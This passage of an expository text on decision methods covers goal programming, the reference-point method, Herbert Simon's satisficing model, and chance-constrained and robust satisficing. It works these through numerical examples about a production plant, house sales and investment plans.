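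- A two-sided goal leaves fewer ties than a one-sided goal, because only plans that hit the target exactly have no penalty.

The second cause conflicts with the obvious cure for low targets. If the managers lower the profit target to 240, many plans tie by meeting the first two goals. Such ties make inefficient plans possible, but they also give lower-ranked goals some influence. Here, the third goal can raise output of B from 12 to about 17.

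Amador Hidalgo and Romero (1989), in *Redundancy in lexicographic goal programming*, examined 20 published cases and found that almost 26% of the priority levels were redundant. González-Pachón and Romero add that all but one case had at least one redundant level, and about half had two or more. A redundant goal is not necessarily a mistake, since a strict ranking is supposed to let higher goals override lower ones, but a reader of those models could easily have believed that goals near the bottom affected the plan.

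An ambitious target for the top-ranked goal can do more damage. If the managers rank emissions first and set the target at zero, the only plan that meets it is (0, 0), which closes the plant and makes the profit goal redundant.

*Optimization in multiple-objective linear programming problems with pre-emptive priorities* takes the opposite approach to repair, arguing that when priorities really are preemptive, it is better to drop the targets and optimize the measures in order of rank. This is reasonable when many plans tie for the best value of the top measure. The plant has no such ties, so ranking emissions first would close it and ranking profit first would give (20, 60). A moderate target for the top measure avoids both outcomes by leaving room for the other goals.

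Another way to leave room is to put the same measure at two levels of the ranking. The managers could ask first for a profit of at least 240, then for emissions of at most 50, and only then for a profit of at least 320. The answer is (50, 0), with a profit of 300 and emissions of 50. Ranking the full profit target first would give (40, 20), which doubles the emissions and raises profit by only 20.

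A further, theoretical objection is that no continuous utility function can represent a strict ranking, because a tiny loss on a higher goal outweighs any gain on a lower one. González-Pachón and Romero do not think this disqualifies the method. They would ask whether the managers' preferences are continuous and, if so, use weights instead of a ranking.

### Scales and weights

Dividing each deviation by its target keeps the choice of units from affecting the plan, but it also makes the weights depend on the targets. If the managers tighten the emissions target from 80 to 20, they also quadruple the penalty for each unit of overshoot, though they may have meant only to ask for lower emissions. A unit of emissions then counts 16 times as much as a unit of profit, instead of four times.

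Scaling by a range avoids this and also works when a target is zero. *On Goal Programming Formulations of the Reference Point Method* (Ogryczak, 2001) describes a version in which the decision maker gives a desired and a required level for each measure, and the distance between them becomes the unit. If the managers want a profit of 320 but require 240, and want emissions of 80 but could tolerate 120, then 80 units of profit count the same as 40 units of emissions. The minimax plan under this scaling misses the profit target by about 6.7 and the emissions target by about 3.3, each a twelfth of its range.

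The managers still have to decide how much each goal matters. González-Pachón and Romero suggest deriving weights from pairwise comparisons of the goals, or from an interactive procedure, and then varying the weights to see whether the plan changes. In the plant with targets of 320 and 80, the managers only need to decide whether the weight on profit is above or below 2.5.

### The reference-point method

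In *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (1980), the engineer Andrzej Wierzbicki proposes a method that needs no separate correction for low targets. He models an organization as a boss and a staff. The boss sets an aspiration level for each measure, and the staff looks for a plan that reaches them all. If no plan does, the staff comes as close as it can. If some plan reaches them with room to spare, the staff uses the surplus to improve the plan further. The boss then either accepts the plan or changes the levels and has the staff search again.

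An achievement function represents the staff's preferences. A simple version measures how far a plan beats each reference level, counts a miss as a negative gain, and maximizes the smallest gain. If several plans tie, it picks the one with the largest total gain. Applied to the plant, with equal weights on profit and emissions, it gives these results:

| Reference levels (profit, emissions) | Plan (x, y) | Profit | Emissions | Smallest gain |
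|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 240, 80 | (45.7, 0) | 274.3 | 45.7 | 34.3 |
| 310, 75 | (45, 10) | 310 | 75 | 0 |
| 320, 80 | (42.9, 14.3) | 314.3 | 85.7 | −5.7 |

The managers can tell from the sign of the smallest gain whether they asked for too little, exactly what the plant can do, or too much. If the targets are out of reach, the reference-point method gives the same plan as minimax goal programming. If the targets are easy, minimax goal programming stops at a penalty of zero, whereas the reference-point method continues to an efficient plan.

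Ogryczak's 1994 version of Wierzbicki's method differs from standard goal programming only in the sign of one penalty for each goal. It gives a negative penalty, or reward, to the deviation on the good side of the level, which standard goal programming never does. Ogryczak proves that the resulting plan is always efficient, for whole-number problems as well as linear ones. The reward must be smaller than the penalty for a miss. Otherwise the solver could raise both of a goal's deviation variables together without increasing the total penalty, and they would no longer measure the gap.

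The method also lets the boss reach any efficient plan just by changing the reference levels. Wierzbicki proves that this holds whatever the staff's other preferences, provided the achievement function meets his conditions. For example, reference levels of 310 and 75 select the plan (45, 10) exactly. With a weighted sum, no weights on profit and emissions make it the only best plan, because it lies partway along an edge and can at best tie with the corners at either end.

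In Wierzbicki's interactive procedure, the computer first shows the best and worst levels of each measure. Each time the manager requests a set of levels, the computer returns one plan for those levels and one more for each measure, which it finds by shifting that measure's reference level. The shift equals the distance between the request and the first plan, so the alternatives are more widely spread when the request is further from what is possible.

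Researchers have disagreed about how balanced minimax solutions are. Romero, Tamiz and Jones (1998), in *Goal programming, compromise programming and reference point method formulations*, examined the utility function behind each method. According to Ogryczak (2001), they claimed that if every reference level is the best value its measure can reach, any minimax solution has equal weighted gaps on all measures. He replies that this holds for two measures when the feasible set is convex, but not in general. For example, a third measure that is always at its best value has no gap, however large the other gaps are.

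### Whether it still counts as satisficing

Ogryczak expresses the disagreement with satisficing as two rules for ranking outcomes. Under strict satisficing, nothing is better than meeting every target exactly, so a profit of 300 with emissions of 50 is no better than 240 with 80. Under what he calls quasi-satisficing, meeting every target is better than missing any of them, but a surplus still counts. The strict rule conflicts with the principle that an outcome is better if one measure improves and the others stay the same.

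He also notices a gap in the basic reference-point method. Suppose three measures have targets, and every plan leaves the first at least one unit below its target. A satisficer should prefer a plan that meets the other two targets exactly to one that misses the second by one unit and beats the third by ten. The basic method does not guarantee this, but a version that minimizes all shortfalls before rewarding any surplus does.

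Wierzbicki anticipated the objection that people satisfice because they lack the time to optimize, whereas the staff in his account always finds an efficient plan. He answers that one could define efficiency relative to the time available, and that the staff does not have to optimize a value function for the whole organization. His first reply is weak, since the mathematics that follows has the staff maximize over all attainable outcomes. The second is stronger, because the boss never has to write down what every outcome is worth.

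Standard goal programming is open to the same objection. Jones and Tamiz (2010), in *Detection and Restoration of Pareto Inefficiency*, trace its philosophy to Simon but note that solving a goal program is mathematically one optimization or a linked series of them. The solver finds the smallest deviation among all feasible plans, even when the managers would have accepted a larger one. The reference-point method is not satisficing if the term means that a surplus has no value. But a manager using Wierzbicki's procedure still satisfices if the term means saying what would be good enough and stopping when it appears, since Wierzbicki expects decision makers to accept one of the computer's plans fairly soon.

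## Simon's rule of searching until an option is good enough

Goal programming and Wierzbicki's method both have to take every feasible plan into account, whereas Herbert Simon started from people who cannot do that. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) wanted to replace the textbook "economic man", who knows his options and can calculate which is best, with a chooser of limited knowledge and ability. He introduced the word "satisficing" a year later, according to Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) in *Satisficing*, their survey of more than 60 years of research on the idea.

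### The model step by step

Simon's model has five parts:

- A, the set of all options open to the chooser
- Å, the options that the chooser considers, which may be a small part of A
- S, the set of possible outcomes
- Sₐ, the outcomes that might follow from a particular option a
- V(s), the pay-off, or value to the chooser, of an outcome s

To maximize the expected pay-off, the chooser needs a value for every outcome and a probability for each outcome of every option. A more cautious rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, requires only the values. Simon saw no evidence that people make such calculations in choices that are at all complex.

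His main simplification is to let V take only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. The choice then has these steps:

1. Find a set of outcomes, S′, that are all satisfactory.
2. Search the considered options for one whose possible outcomes all lie in S′.
3. If the search examines options one at a time, take the first that passes.

An option is good enough only if every possible outcome is satisfactory, so the chooser doesn't need probabilities. Choosing the option most likely to have a satisfactory outcome would be less strict, but it would be maximizing again.

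The chooser can start with only a vague idea of where each option leads and investigate only the options that might lead to S′, the set of satisfactory outcomes. Once the chooser finds a satisfactory option, more information cannot improve the choice, because satisfactory outcomes already have the highest possible pay-off, 1.

Simon's example is an owner who will sell a house for $15,000 or more. The two-valued pay-off treats offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally good, although any owner would prefer $25,000. Simon replies that offers may arrive one at a time, so the owner has to accept or reject $16,000 without knowing whether $25,000 will follow. His other reply is that money above the acceptable price may matter so little that two values are a fair approximation. The first reply is stronger here because the extra $9,000 is more than half the acceptable price.

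When buyers arrive in sequence, the market determines which satisfactory offer comes first. In other cases the order of search depends on the searcher, and Simon admits that no theory predicts it. Two people with the same options and aspiration level can therefore choose differently. Someone who knew all the satisfactory options could pick one at random, but Simon's searcher stops before finding them all.

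### Two chess positions

In chess, the rule can save a player a lot of calculation. Every position is won, lost or drawn under perfect play, but a player recognizes only some of them as clearly won. Simon describes a player choosing White's 20th move. The player picks a move that leads to a clearly won position if Black replies in a certain way, and then examines Black's other replies. If they all lead to clearly won positions, the player stops searching. If any of them does not, the player rejects the move and tries another.

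Simon tried this procedure on two middle-game chess positions. He estimated that there are about 10²⁴ legal sequences of 16 moves, eight by each side. The procedure cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each position.

Simon made these rough estimates from two positions that he worked through himself. He also notes that the saving depends on the game, because players must be able to recognize a significant share of the won positions as won. If they could recognize very few, they might search for a long time without finding a satisfactory move, even when many moves would win.

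### Several aspirations with no common scale

People often care about several things that they cannot convert into one another. Simon's example is someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige. He replaces the single pay-off with a list, V₁, V₂ and so on, and gives each entry its own aspiration level, k₁, k₂ and so on. An outcome is satisfactory if

- Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i

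A job seeker following Simon's rule sets a minimum salary and a minimum level of prestige, but never has to decide how much salary would make up for less prestige. The same rule works for a group, with a minimum pay-off for each member.

Simon had seen why such exchange rates can be missing. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), his Nobel lecture, he recalls a study of Milwaukee's playgrounds in 1934–35. The school board and the public works department ran them jointly and seemed to agree on the aims, but they kept disputing how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. They could not follow the economics textbook rule of shifting money until the last dollar did equal good in both uses, because nobody could measure what a dollar achieved in either. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while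 the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance.

Separate aspiration levels would have let the two managers accept a budget without settling that disagreement, but only if the money covered both minimums. The rule also treats a near miss like a large one, so a job slightly below the minimum on climate fails, however high the salary. Weighted goal programming would weigh the salary against the miss, but someone would first have to set the weights.

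An eye-tracking experiment gives some evidence that people choose this way. *A Satisficing Choice Model* (Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe, 2012) studied choices among familiar brands of instant noodles. Artinger and colleagues report that a model with a separate aspiration level for each attribute predicted the choices much more closely than a model based on expected utility. But when a product met all their aspirations, the shoppers gathered some more information to verify the choice before they stopped searching.

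### A required pay-off as one more inequality

Simon observed that in linear programming, a required pay-off becomes one more inequality. The planner sets a minimum profit instead of seeking the highest one, then tests whether any plan meets it along with the hard constraints. Any plan that does is acceptable, even if another would earn more.

Suppose the managers of the plant want a profit of at least 320 and emissions of at most 80. They add two inequalities to the limits on machine hours and material:

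- 6x + 4y ≥ 320
- x + 3y ≤ 80

As before, no plan meets both targets, so the test leaves the managers without a plan, whereas the goal program with equal weights gave them (44, 12). A satisficer would lower an aspiration and test again. If the required profit drops to 310, several plans pass, including (45, 10) and (44, 12), and the managers take whichever they find first.

If at least one plan meets every target, a goal program with only one-sided goals accepts exactly the plans that pass Simon's test. If no plan does, the program still computes an optimum, but it needs a penalty weight for each deviation from a target. Simon's test needs no weights, but it doesn't show which aspiration to lower.

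For a linear program, testing feasibility instead of optimizing saves little work, because solvers often find a feasible plan by minimizing the total amount by which a trial plan violates the constraints. This minimization is itself a linear program and closely resembles a goal program. The saving is much greater in problems like chess, where nobody can compute the best move but a player can sometimes recognize a good one.

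### How aspirations rise and fall

A fixed aspiration level doesn't guarantee that a satisfactory option exists, or that only a few do. Simon addresses both problems by letting the level change with experience. It falls when satisfactory options are hard to find, until some option meets it, and rises when they are easy to find, so that fewer options qualify. Simon says only that this "tends" to secure a solution and to make it nearly unique, and he calls the principle vague.

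Artinger and colleagues summarize Simon's rule as a procedure in which the chooser sets a level, takes the first option that meets it, and lowers the level if nothing has met it within a fixed period. They cite Artinger and Gigerenzer's study of the online used-car market, where almost all dealers priced this way. The dealers started high and cut the price at fixed intervals, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. As a result, a dealer could offer two nearly identical cars at different prices because one had been on sale longer. Dealers in densely populated areas with more competitors cut prices sooner, so they seem to have adapted the rule to local conditions.

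A chooser who finds nothing satisfactory can look for new options instead of lowering the aspiration. Simon calls choosers more persistent the more they rely on this wider search. He gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. They were extremely reluctant to limit themselves to the options he gave, and tried to invent safer ones.

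The upward adjustment can turn a modest target into a demanding one. Suppose the plant's managers care only about profit and raise their aspiration each time they find a plan that meets it. At 330, they can still choose (15, 60), which runs the machines for 90 hours and causes no breakdowns. Above 340, every plan that meets the aspiration needs more than 90 hours. At 360, only the profit-maximizing plan is left, with its breakdown cost of 100, so the managers end up maximizing profit without having set out to do so.

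Aspirations stop rising only when better options are hard to find. With a solver, managers can find a plan that earns 355 about as easily as one that earns 300, so their aspiration might keep rising until it reached the maximum. Falling aspirations are also dangerous, since an emissions standard would drop simply because it was hard to meet. A limit that must not move should therefore be a hard constraint.

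Much depends on how fast the aspiration level changes and what causes it to change, and research has not settled either question. In *Simon's bounded rationality*, a commentary on Simon's 1955 article, Giarlotta and Petralia (2024) write that there is no generally accepted theory of how aspirations change.

### Is satisficing just optimizing with search costs?

A maximizer would also stop early if searching were expensive enough. Giarlotta and Petralia note that once the chooser's utility includes the costs of computation, the problem becomes ordinary maximization again. They cite the economist George Stigler's 1961 theory of search, in which someone buying a second-hand car, for example, keeps looking until the cost of another search equals its expected benefit.

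Simon had already worked out a version of this argument in the appendix to his 1955 article. The owner of the house sets an acceptance price each day and takes the highest offer above it. If the house is certain to sell by a final day, the owner can find the best acceptance prices by working backward from that day. On any earlier day, the best price equals what the owner can expect to get by keeping the house that day and setting later prices optimally.

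Take an invented case with three days and one offer a day, where every amount between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely. The owner accepts anything on the third day and so expects $15,000 then, which makes $15,000 the best acceptance price for the second day. On that day, half of all offers exceed $15,000, and those average $17,500. The owner who reaches the second day therefore expects

- ½ × 17,500 + ½ × 15,000 = 16,250

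This is the best acceptance price for the first day. An aspiration level can therefore come from maximizing, and it falls as the deadline approaches.

Simon replied that an owner can use an acceptance price just by comparing it with each offer, but needs almost complete information about the probabilities of offers in every later period to calculate the best price. An owner without that information will start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in, without calculating any probabilities.

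The invented case shows what this information is worth. Suppose the market might be weaker, with offers between $6,000 and $16,000. The table gives the average sale price for three pairs of acceptance prices, with any offer accepted on the third day:

| Acceptance prices, day 1 and day 2 | Offers of $10,000–20,000 | Offers of $6,000–16,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| $16,250, then $15,000 (best for the stronger market) | $16,950 | $11,450 |
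| $12,250, then $11,000 (best for the weaker market) | $15,970 | $12,950 |
| $15,000, then $12,000 (a rough rule) | $16,650 | $12,530 |

The rough rule comes second in both markets. It loses about $300 in one and $420 in the other, compared with about $1,000 and $1,500 for an owner who applies the best prices for the wrong market. An owner who could give each market a probability could calculate a rule that does at least as well on average, but that would take even more information.

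Simon argues that a chooser could work out how long to keep searching if it could measure pay-offs and search costs on the same scale, but in general it knows neither the costs nor the weights for combining several pay-offs. Counting the cost of calculation also leads to a regress, an argument Artinger and colleagues take from the economist John Conlisk. Working out how much to calculate is itself a calculation with a cost, and so is working out how much effort to put into that.

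Stopping at a threshold does not by itself show that someone is satisficing, because optimal rules often have the same form. In the "secretary problem", an employer interviews candidates in random order and cannot call anyone back. The employer has the best chance of hiring the top candidate by passing over the first 37% and then taking the first who is better than all of them. Simon even allowed that, in the long run, adapting aspirations might be equivalent to optimal choice with search costs, but the chooser would reach that result through adaptation, without having to calculate it. The satisficing and optimizing accounts also differ on how a threshold should move when the task changes, which an experiment can test.

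### An experiment on when people stop

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) had students at New York University choose among amounts of money, each written in words as an arithmetic problem. Each screen offered 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option required three or seven additions and subtractions. The students knew the distribution of the amounts, which averaged about $4 and could not exceed $35.

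In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option in almost 38% of rounds and on average gave up 17% of the highest available amount. With 40 options of seven operations each, they missed the best one 65% of the time.

We cannot tell from the final choice alone why someone stopped searching. In a second experiment, with 76 students and 1,066 rounds, the students could change their selection at any time within two minutes. Their pay depended on the option they had selected at a random moment that they learned only afterwards, so it was in their interest always to select the best option they had found so far. Caplin and colleagues could then see which values the students rejected as well as which they accepted.

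Most students switched from lower amounts to higher ones, as people would if they worked out one option at a time. For 68 of the 76, this pattern was clearly stronger than random switching would produce. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the value at which these students stopped searching:

| Options on screen | Threshold, three operations | Threshold, seven operations |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
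| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A fixed threshold for each type of screen matched about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple, and about 78% when they were long. Arbitrary stopping would have matched 50%. The researchers estimated the thresholds from the same decisions, so these percentages are somewhat higher than they would be for new decisions.

They also tested two other explanations. If the students had searched for a fixed time, those who found a high value early would have kept looking, but they stopped quickly. If the students had examined every option and made arithmetic errors, simulations suggest they would have missed the best option in 44% of the hardest rounds. They actually missed it in 81%.

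The comparison with optimal search bears directly on the objection. A maximizer should stop at the value u for which the expected gain from one more option equals the cost c of working it out:

- ∫ (z − u) dF(z) = c, taken over all values z above u

Here F is the distribution of the amounts. The number of options on the screen doesn't appear in the equation, so it should not affect the threshold. Harder sums raise c, which should lower the threshold. The students' thresholds fell with harder sums, but they also rose with the number of options. In the second experiment, a later selection was less likely to count, so a maximizer's threshold should have fallen as time passed. Caplin and colleagues found no evidence that the students' thresholds did. They suggest that the students may have been using a rule of thumb that works reasonably well in many settings, as Simon had proposed.

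In other experiments, people's behavior fell somewhere between the two accounts. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked eye movements during choices under time pressure and found a stopping rule that combined features of optimal search and satisficing. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Information Acquisition*, studied a rule under which people weigh the costs and benefits of their next step as if it were their last chance to search. This rule falls short of full optimization but involves more calculation than comparing an option with an aspiration level.

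### When satisficing does well

How well satisficing works depends on what the chooser can know. Artinger and colleagues conclude that it typically does worse than optimization under risk, meaning that the chooser knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities. It can do better under uncertainty, when nobody can list all the possible outcomes in advance, and in problems too large for anyone to compute the best answer.

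Part of their explanation is statistical. A prediction rule can go wrong through bias, because it has the wrong form, or through variance, because it depends too much on the particular data used to fit it. A complicated rule usually has less bias but more variance, because it has more quantities to estimate. When data are scarce, a simple rule with a few thresholds can be more accurate overall. In one study they cite, a rule that counted the good and bad features of early-stage ventures predicted success with 83% accuracy, compared with 79% for a linear model. In another study, of 63 datasets, the advantage of simple rules disappeared as the amount of data grew.

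This evidence only partly supports Simon. Many of the rules in the survey classify or predict something, and researchers could check the answers. The rules' success shows that thresholds can be an efficient way to use limited information, but it doesn't show that people do better by aiming for less. Artinger and colleagues acknowledge that the tests used inference problems for convenience, though most of the rules could also apply to choices based on preferences.

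In his Nobel lecture, Simon describes two ways to simplify a decision that is too complex to optimize. One can find the optimum for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. He and his colleagues had used the first approach to study how a factory should adjust production and employment when demand fluctuates. They assumed that all costs were quadratic, so the best decision rule was linear and needed only the expected level of future sales. The rule was optimal in the model but at best satisfactory in a real factory. Simon held that neither approach "in general, dominates the other".

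Goal programming belongs to the first approach. The plant's program finds the exact optimum for a model that leaves out the cost of breakdowns. If the managers tried plans on the actual equipment and stopped at the first that earned at least 300, they would reject (20, 60), which earns only 260 after breakdowns, and accept (15, 60), which earns 330. They would avoid the breakdowns without modelling them, because the cost would reduce the profit they measured. But damage that never appeared in the plant's accounts would not affect their search.

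## Targets when outcomes are uncertain

Simon's chooser accepts an option only if all its possible outcomes are satisfactory. When profit depends on demand or the weather, hardly any plan meets that requirement, because enough bad luck could push profit below almost any target. Planners therefore use looser requirements, such as meeting the target on average, meeting it with at least a stated probability, or having the highest probability of meeting it among the available plans.

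Two hypothetical plans have profits that follow normal distributions (bell curves). Plan A has a mean profit of 320 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of its outcomes lie between 300 and 340. Plan B has a mean of 310 and a standard deviation of 5.

If the target is 310, both plans meet it on average. A goal program that used expected profits would record no shortfall for either, although B misses the target half the time and A misses it 31% of the time. If the managers instead want at least a 95% chance of a profit of at least 300, only B qualifies. Its chance is 98%, compared with 84% for A.

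### Chance constraints

Charnes, Cooper and Gifford Symonds developed chance constraints in the 1950s while scheduling the production and storage of heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey. A chance constraint only has to hold with a stated probability. In *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), Charnes and Cooper presented the idea as a general method for planning over time under uncertainty.

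Suppose that the plant from the earlier sections no longer has exactly 100 machine hours. The number of hours, H, now varies normally around a mean of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the managers want to stay within it 95% of the time:

- P(2x + y ≤ H) ≥ 0.95

A normal variable exceeds its mean minus 1.645 standard deviations 95% of the time. The constraint therefore holds exactly when

- 2x + y ≤ 100 − 1.645 × 5 ≈ 91.8

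This is a linear constraint with no random element, which Charnes and Cooper call a deterministic equivalent. The most profitable plan is now about (11.8, 68.2), which earns 344 instead of 360. Raising the required probability to 99% cuts the usable hours to 88.4 and the profit to 337.

The calculation is harder if the profit on each unit is random, because the standard deviation then depends on the plan. The requirement that profit reach a target t with 95% probability becomes

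- mean profit − 1.645 × standard deviation ≥ t

The standard deviation is not a linear function of the plan, so this is no longer a linear program. But the constraint is convex for any required probability above 50%, so a plan that no small change can improve is the best one overall, which makes the problem much easier to solve. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963), Charnes and Cooper established convex equivalents for a general class of linear decision rules, which set later decisions as linear functions of what the planner has observed by then.

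When a problem spans several periods, the modeler must choose when to calculate the probability of meeting a target. Charnes and Kirby (1965), in *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming*, distinguish total from conditional chance constraints. Suppose a retailer must have at least a 90% chance of meeting demand in its second month. Under a total constraint, the retailer calculates that probability before the first month begins, so a 75% chance after a bad first month is acceptable if higher chances after better first months bring the overall probability to 90%. A conditional constraint requires at least a 90% chance whatever happened in the first month. Charnes and Kirby point out that, after some events, there may be no decision that satisfies the conditional constraint.

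### Making success as likely as possible

A chance constraint limits which plans are acceptable but doesn't determine which of them is best. Charnes and Cooper's 1963 paper covers three objectives for making that choice. The E model maximizes the expected value, the V model minimizes the variance, and the P model maximizes the probability of reaching a given level. They presented the P model as a way to study Simon's satisficing alongside the more traditional objectives.

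Of the two invented plans, the E model selects A and the V model selects B. The P model's choice depends on the target:

| Target | Chance that A reaches it | Chance that B reaches it | P model's choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 300 | 84% | 98% | B |
| 306.7 | 75% | 75% | tie |
| 310 | 69% | 50% | A |
| 330 | 31% | 0.003% | A |

For normal profits, maximizing the probability is the same as maximizing the number of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the target:

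- (mean − t) / standard deviation

With a target of 300, this is 20/20 = 1 for A and 10/5 = 2 for B. With a target of 330, it is −0.5 for A and −4 for B.

The two plans differ in both mean and spread. To see the effect of spread alone, suppose the managers could reduce A's standard deviation from 20 to 5 without changing its mean of 320. That would raise the chance of reaching 300 from 84% to almost 100% but cut the chance of reaching 330 from 31% to 2%. The same rule therefore leads managers to avoid risk when the target is below the mean and to seek it when the target is above the mean.

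Charnes and Kirby defend the P model by arguing that people and firms often prefer a likely modest success to an unlikely large one. That preference fits the choice of B when the target is 300. When the target is 330, the rule selects the gamble because B is almost certain to fall short. This makes sense for a firm that will go bankrupt if its profit is below 330, since it has nothing to lose by taking risks, but much less sense if 330 was only an optimistic budget figure.

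Two sets of decisions can tie under the P model even when one earns more in every case, as can also happen with low targets in goal programming. Charnes and Kirby therefore expect many optimal solutions, and regard this as a natural result of wanting only to reach a certain level.

### The size of a miss

Neither a chance constraint nor the P model accounts for how far a plan falls short when it fails. This can discourage diversification. Suppose an investor has 100 to put into two bonds. Each pays 105 per 100 invested with 96% probability and otherwise pays nothing, and defaults are independent. The investor wants at least 100 back.

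Putting everything into one bond succeeds 96% of the time. Splitting the money succeeds only if both bonds pay, which happens 92% of the time. A required probability of 95% therefore allows the single bond but rules out the split, even though splitting reduces the chance of losing everything from 4% to 0.16%. A chance constraint on a pay-off is a condition on a quantile, the level that a stated share of outcomes falls below. *Risk and Asset Allocation*, a finance textbook, concludes more generally that criteria based on quantiles fail to promote diversification.

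One remedy is conditional value-at-risk, the average result over a stated worst share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. That average is 21 for the single bond and 51 for the split, so this measure favors splitting.

Brown and Sim's *Satisficing Measures for Analysis of Risky Positions* (2009) similarly accounts for bad outcomes when ranking by targets. Its satisficing measures rate an investment by its ability to reach a target, and the paper shows that they are dual to risk measures. Roughly, an investor using a risk measure fixes a degree of caution and finds how large the loss could be, while an investor using a satisficing measure fixes the target and finds the greatest degree of caution at which the investment still meets it. One such measure is the smallest share of worst outcomes whose average still reaches the target, where a smaller share is better. For a target of 300, that share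 is about 38% for plan A and 6% for plan B.

Brown and Sim identify a class of these measures that rewards diversification and leads to portfolio problems that computers can solve efficiently. They argue that investors often find it much more natural to name a target than a tolerance for risk. With a target of 330, the measure based on worst outcomes rejects both A and B, because even the average over all their outcomes is below the target, whereas the P model favors A's gamble.

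### Targets in place of utilities

So far the target has been a known number. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, let the target be uncertain. For example, a company may want to satisfy its customers without knowing exactly what they require. The decision maker then chooses the plan whose result, X, is most likely to be at least as good as the target, T.

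This rule is mathematically the same as maximizing expected utility, provided that T is independent of X. Define the utility of a result x as the probability that x meets the target:

- U(x) = P(T ≤ x)

Averaging U over a plan's possible results gives the probability that the plan meets the target. Conversely, a bounded, increasing utility function, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, has the properties of a cumulative probability distribution, so one can treat it as the distribution of some target. Bordley and LiCalzi conclude that nobody could tell whether someone who obeys Leonard Savage's axioms, the standard foundation for expected utility, is maximizing expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target.

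A known target gives a utility function with a single step, from 0 just below the target to 1 at the target, and uncertainty about the target smooths that step. If the target for the two invented plans is normally distributed around 300 with a standard deviation below 10, plan B is more likely to meet it, as it was when the target was exactly 300. The plans tie at a standard deviation of 10, and above that plan A is more likely to meet the target. With a standard deviation of 20, A meets it 76% of the time and B 69%. As the target becomes less certain, A's higher mean comes to matter more than B's smaller spread.

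If the most likely target is the status quo, U is S-shaped and steepest at that point. The decision maker is then cautious about gains and takes risks to avoid losses, as people do in Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. The fixed-target example showed an extreme form of this pattern. Brown, De Giorgi and Sim (2009), in *A Satisficing Alternative to Prospect Theory*, propose another target-based approach that requires only an aspiration level. Unlike expected utility, it accounts for the Allais paradox, in which people give extra weight to certainty, and the Ellsberg paradox, in which they avoid unknown odds.

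Bordley and LiCalzi's equivalence with ordinary utility fails when the target is correlated with the result. A 5% portfolio return might be enough when inflation is low but not when it is high. An investor could set a target for each level of inflation, calculate the chance of meeting each one, and average those chances, weighted by the probability of each inflation level. Bordley and LiCalzi think this is easier than comparing the utility of the same 5% across different states of the world.

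Targets can also show how several goals depend on one another. In their example, a house is worth buying if its price is reasonable, or if its location and facilities are both satisfactory. Suppose that the chances of a satisfactory price, location and facilities are 60%, 70% and 80%, independently. The chance that the house is worth buying is

- 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.82

Engineers use the same calculation for a machine with backup parts. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* develops this analogy and shows that the target approach gives preferences equivalent to those from conventional utility functions with several attributes.

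Targets are therefore a convenient way to state preferences, but the decision maker still has to find the plan with the highest score. Bordley and LiCalzi say explicitly that they keep the optimizing principle.

### Robust satisficing

The methods above need a probability distribution, and a distribution estimated from a short history may be badly wrong. Optimizing makes the error worse. Suppose two plans both have a true expected profit of 300, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. At least one estimate is too high in three cases out of four, so the higher estimate averages 305. A manager who picks the plan with the higher estimate should expect profit to fall short of that estimate by 5 on average. Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse.

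*What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) describes robust satisficing as an alternative to maximizing. The chooser decides what outcome would be good enough, then looks for the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

Long, Sim and Zhou (2021), in *Robust Satisficing*, turn this into an optimization problem. Let τ be an acceptable expected cost, P̂ the distribution of the historical data, and Δ(P, P̂) the distance between P̂ and another distribution P. Their model minimizes k, which cannot be negative, subject to

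- expected cost under P − τ ≤ k × Δ(P, P̂), for every possible P

They mainly use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if every recorded demand were 3 units higher, the new distribution would be a distance of 3 from the old one.

When P equals P̂, the distance is zero, so the plan must meet the target on the historical data. Under other distributions it may miss the target, but by at most k times the distance. Long and colleagues call k the plan's fragility. Since the lowest cost achievable on the historical data is probably too optimistic, managers set τ somewhat above it and use the slack to reduce fragility.

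Robust optimization, the better-known method, instead fixes a maximum distance r and minimizes the worst expected cost within it. Managers may find it hard to choose r, and the plan isn't designed to protect against anything farther away. Long and colleagues illustrate the problem with stores that can order stock at a cost of 1 per unit in advance or 2 per unit in an emergency.

Suppose a planner orders stock for four stores, each with a forecast demand of zero and a possible demand of up to 10. Each unit ordered costs 1, and each unit short costs 2. If the planner guards against a total demand of up to 10, the worst case puts it all at one store. Ordering nothing then costs 20, while ordering one unit for every store costs 4 + 2 × 9 = 22. Robust optimization therefore orders nothing, which would cost 80 if every store needed 10 units. Robust satisficing with a target cost of 4 also covers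 these larger demands. It minimizes fragility, the largest cost overrun per unit of demand above the forecast. Ordering nothing has a fragility of 1.9, and ordering one unit for each store lowers it to 1.8.

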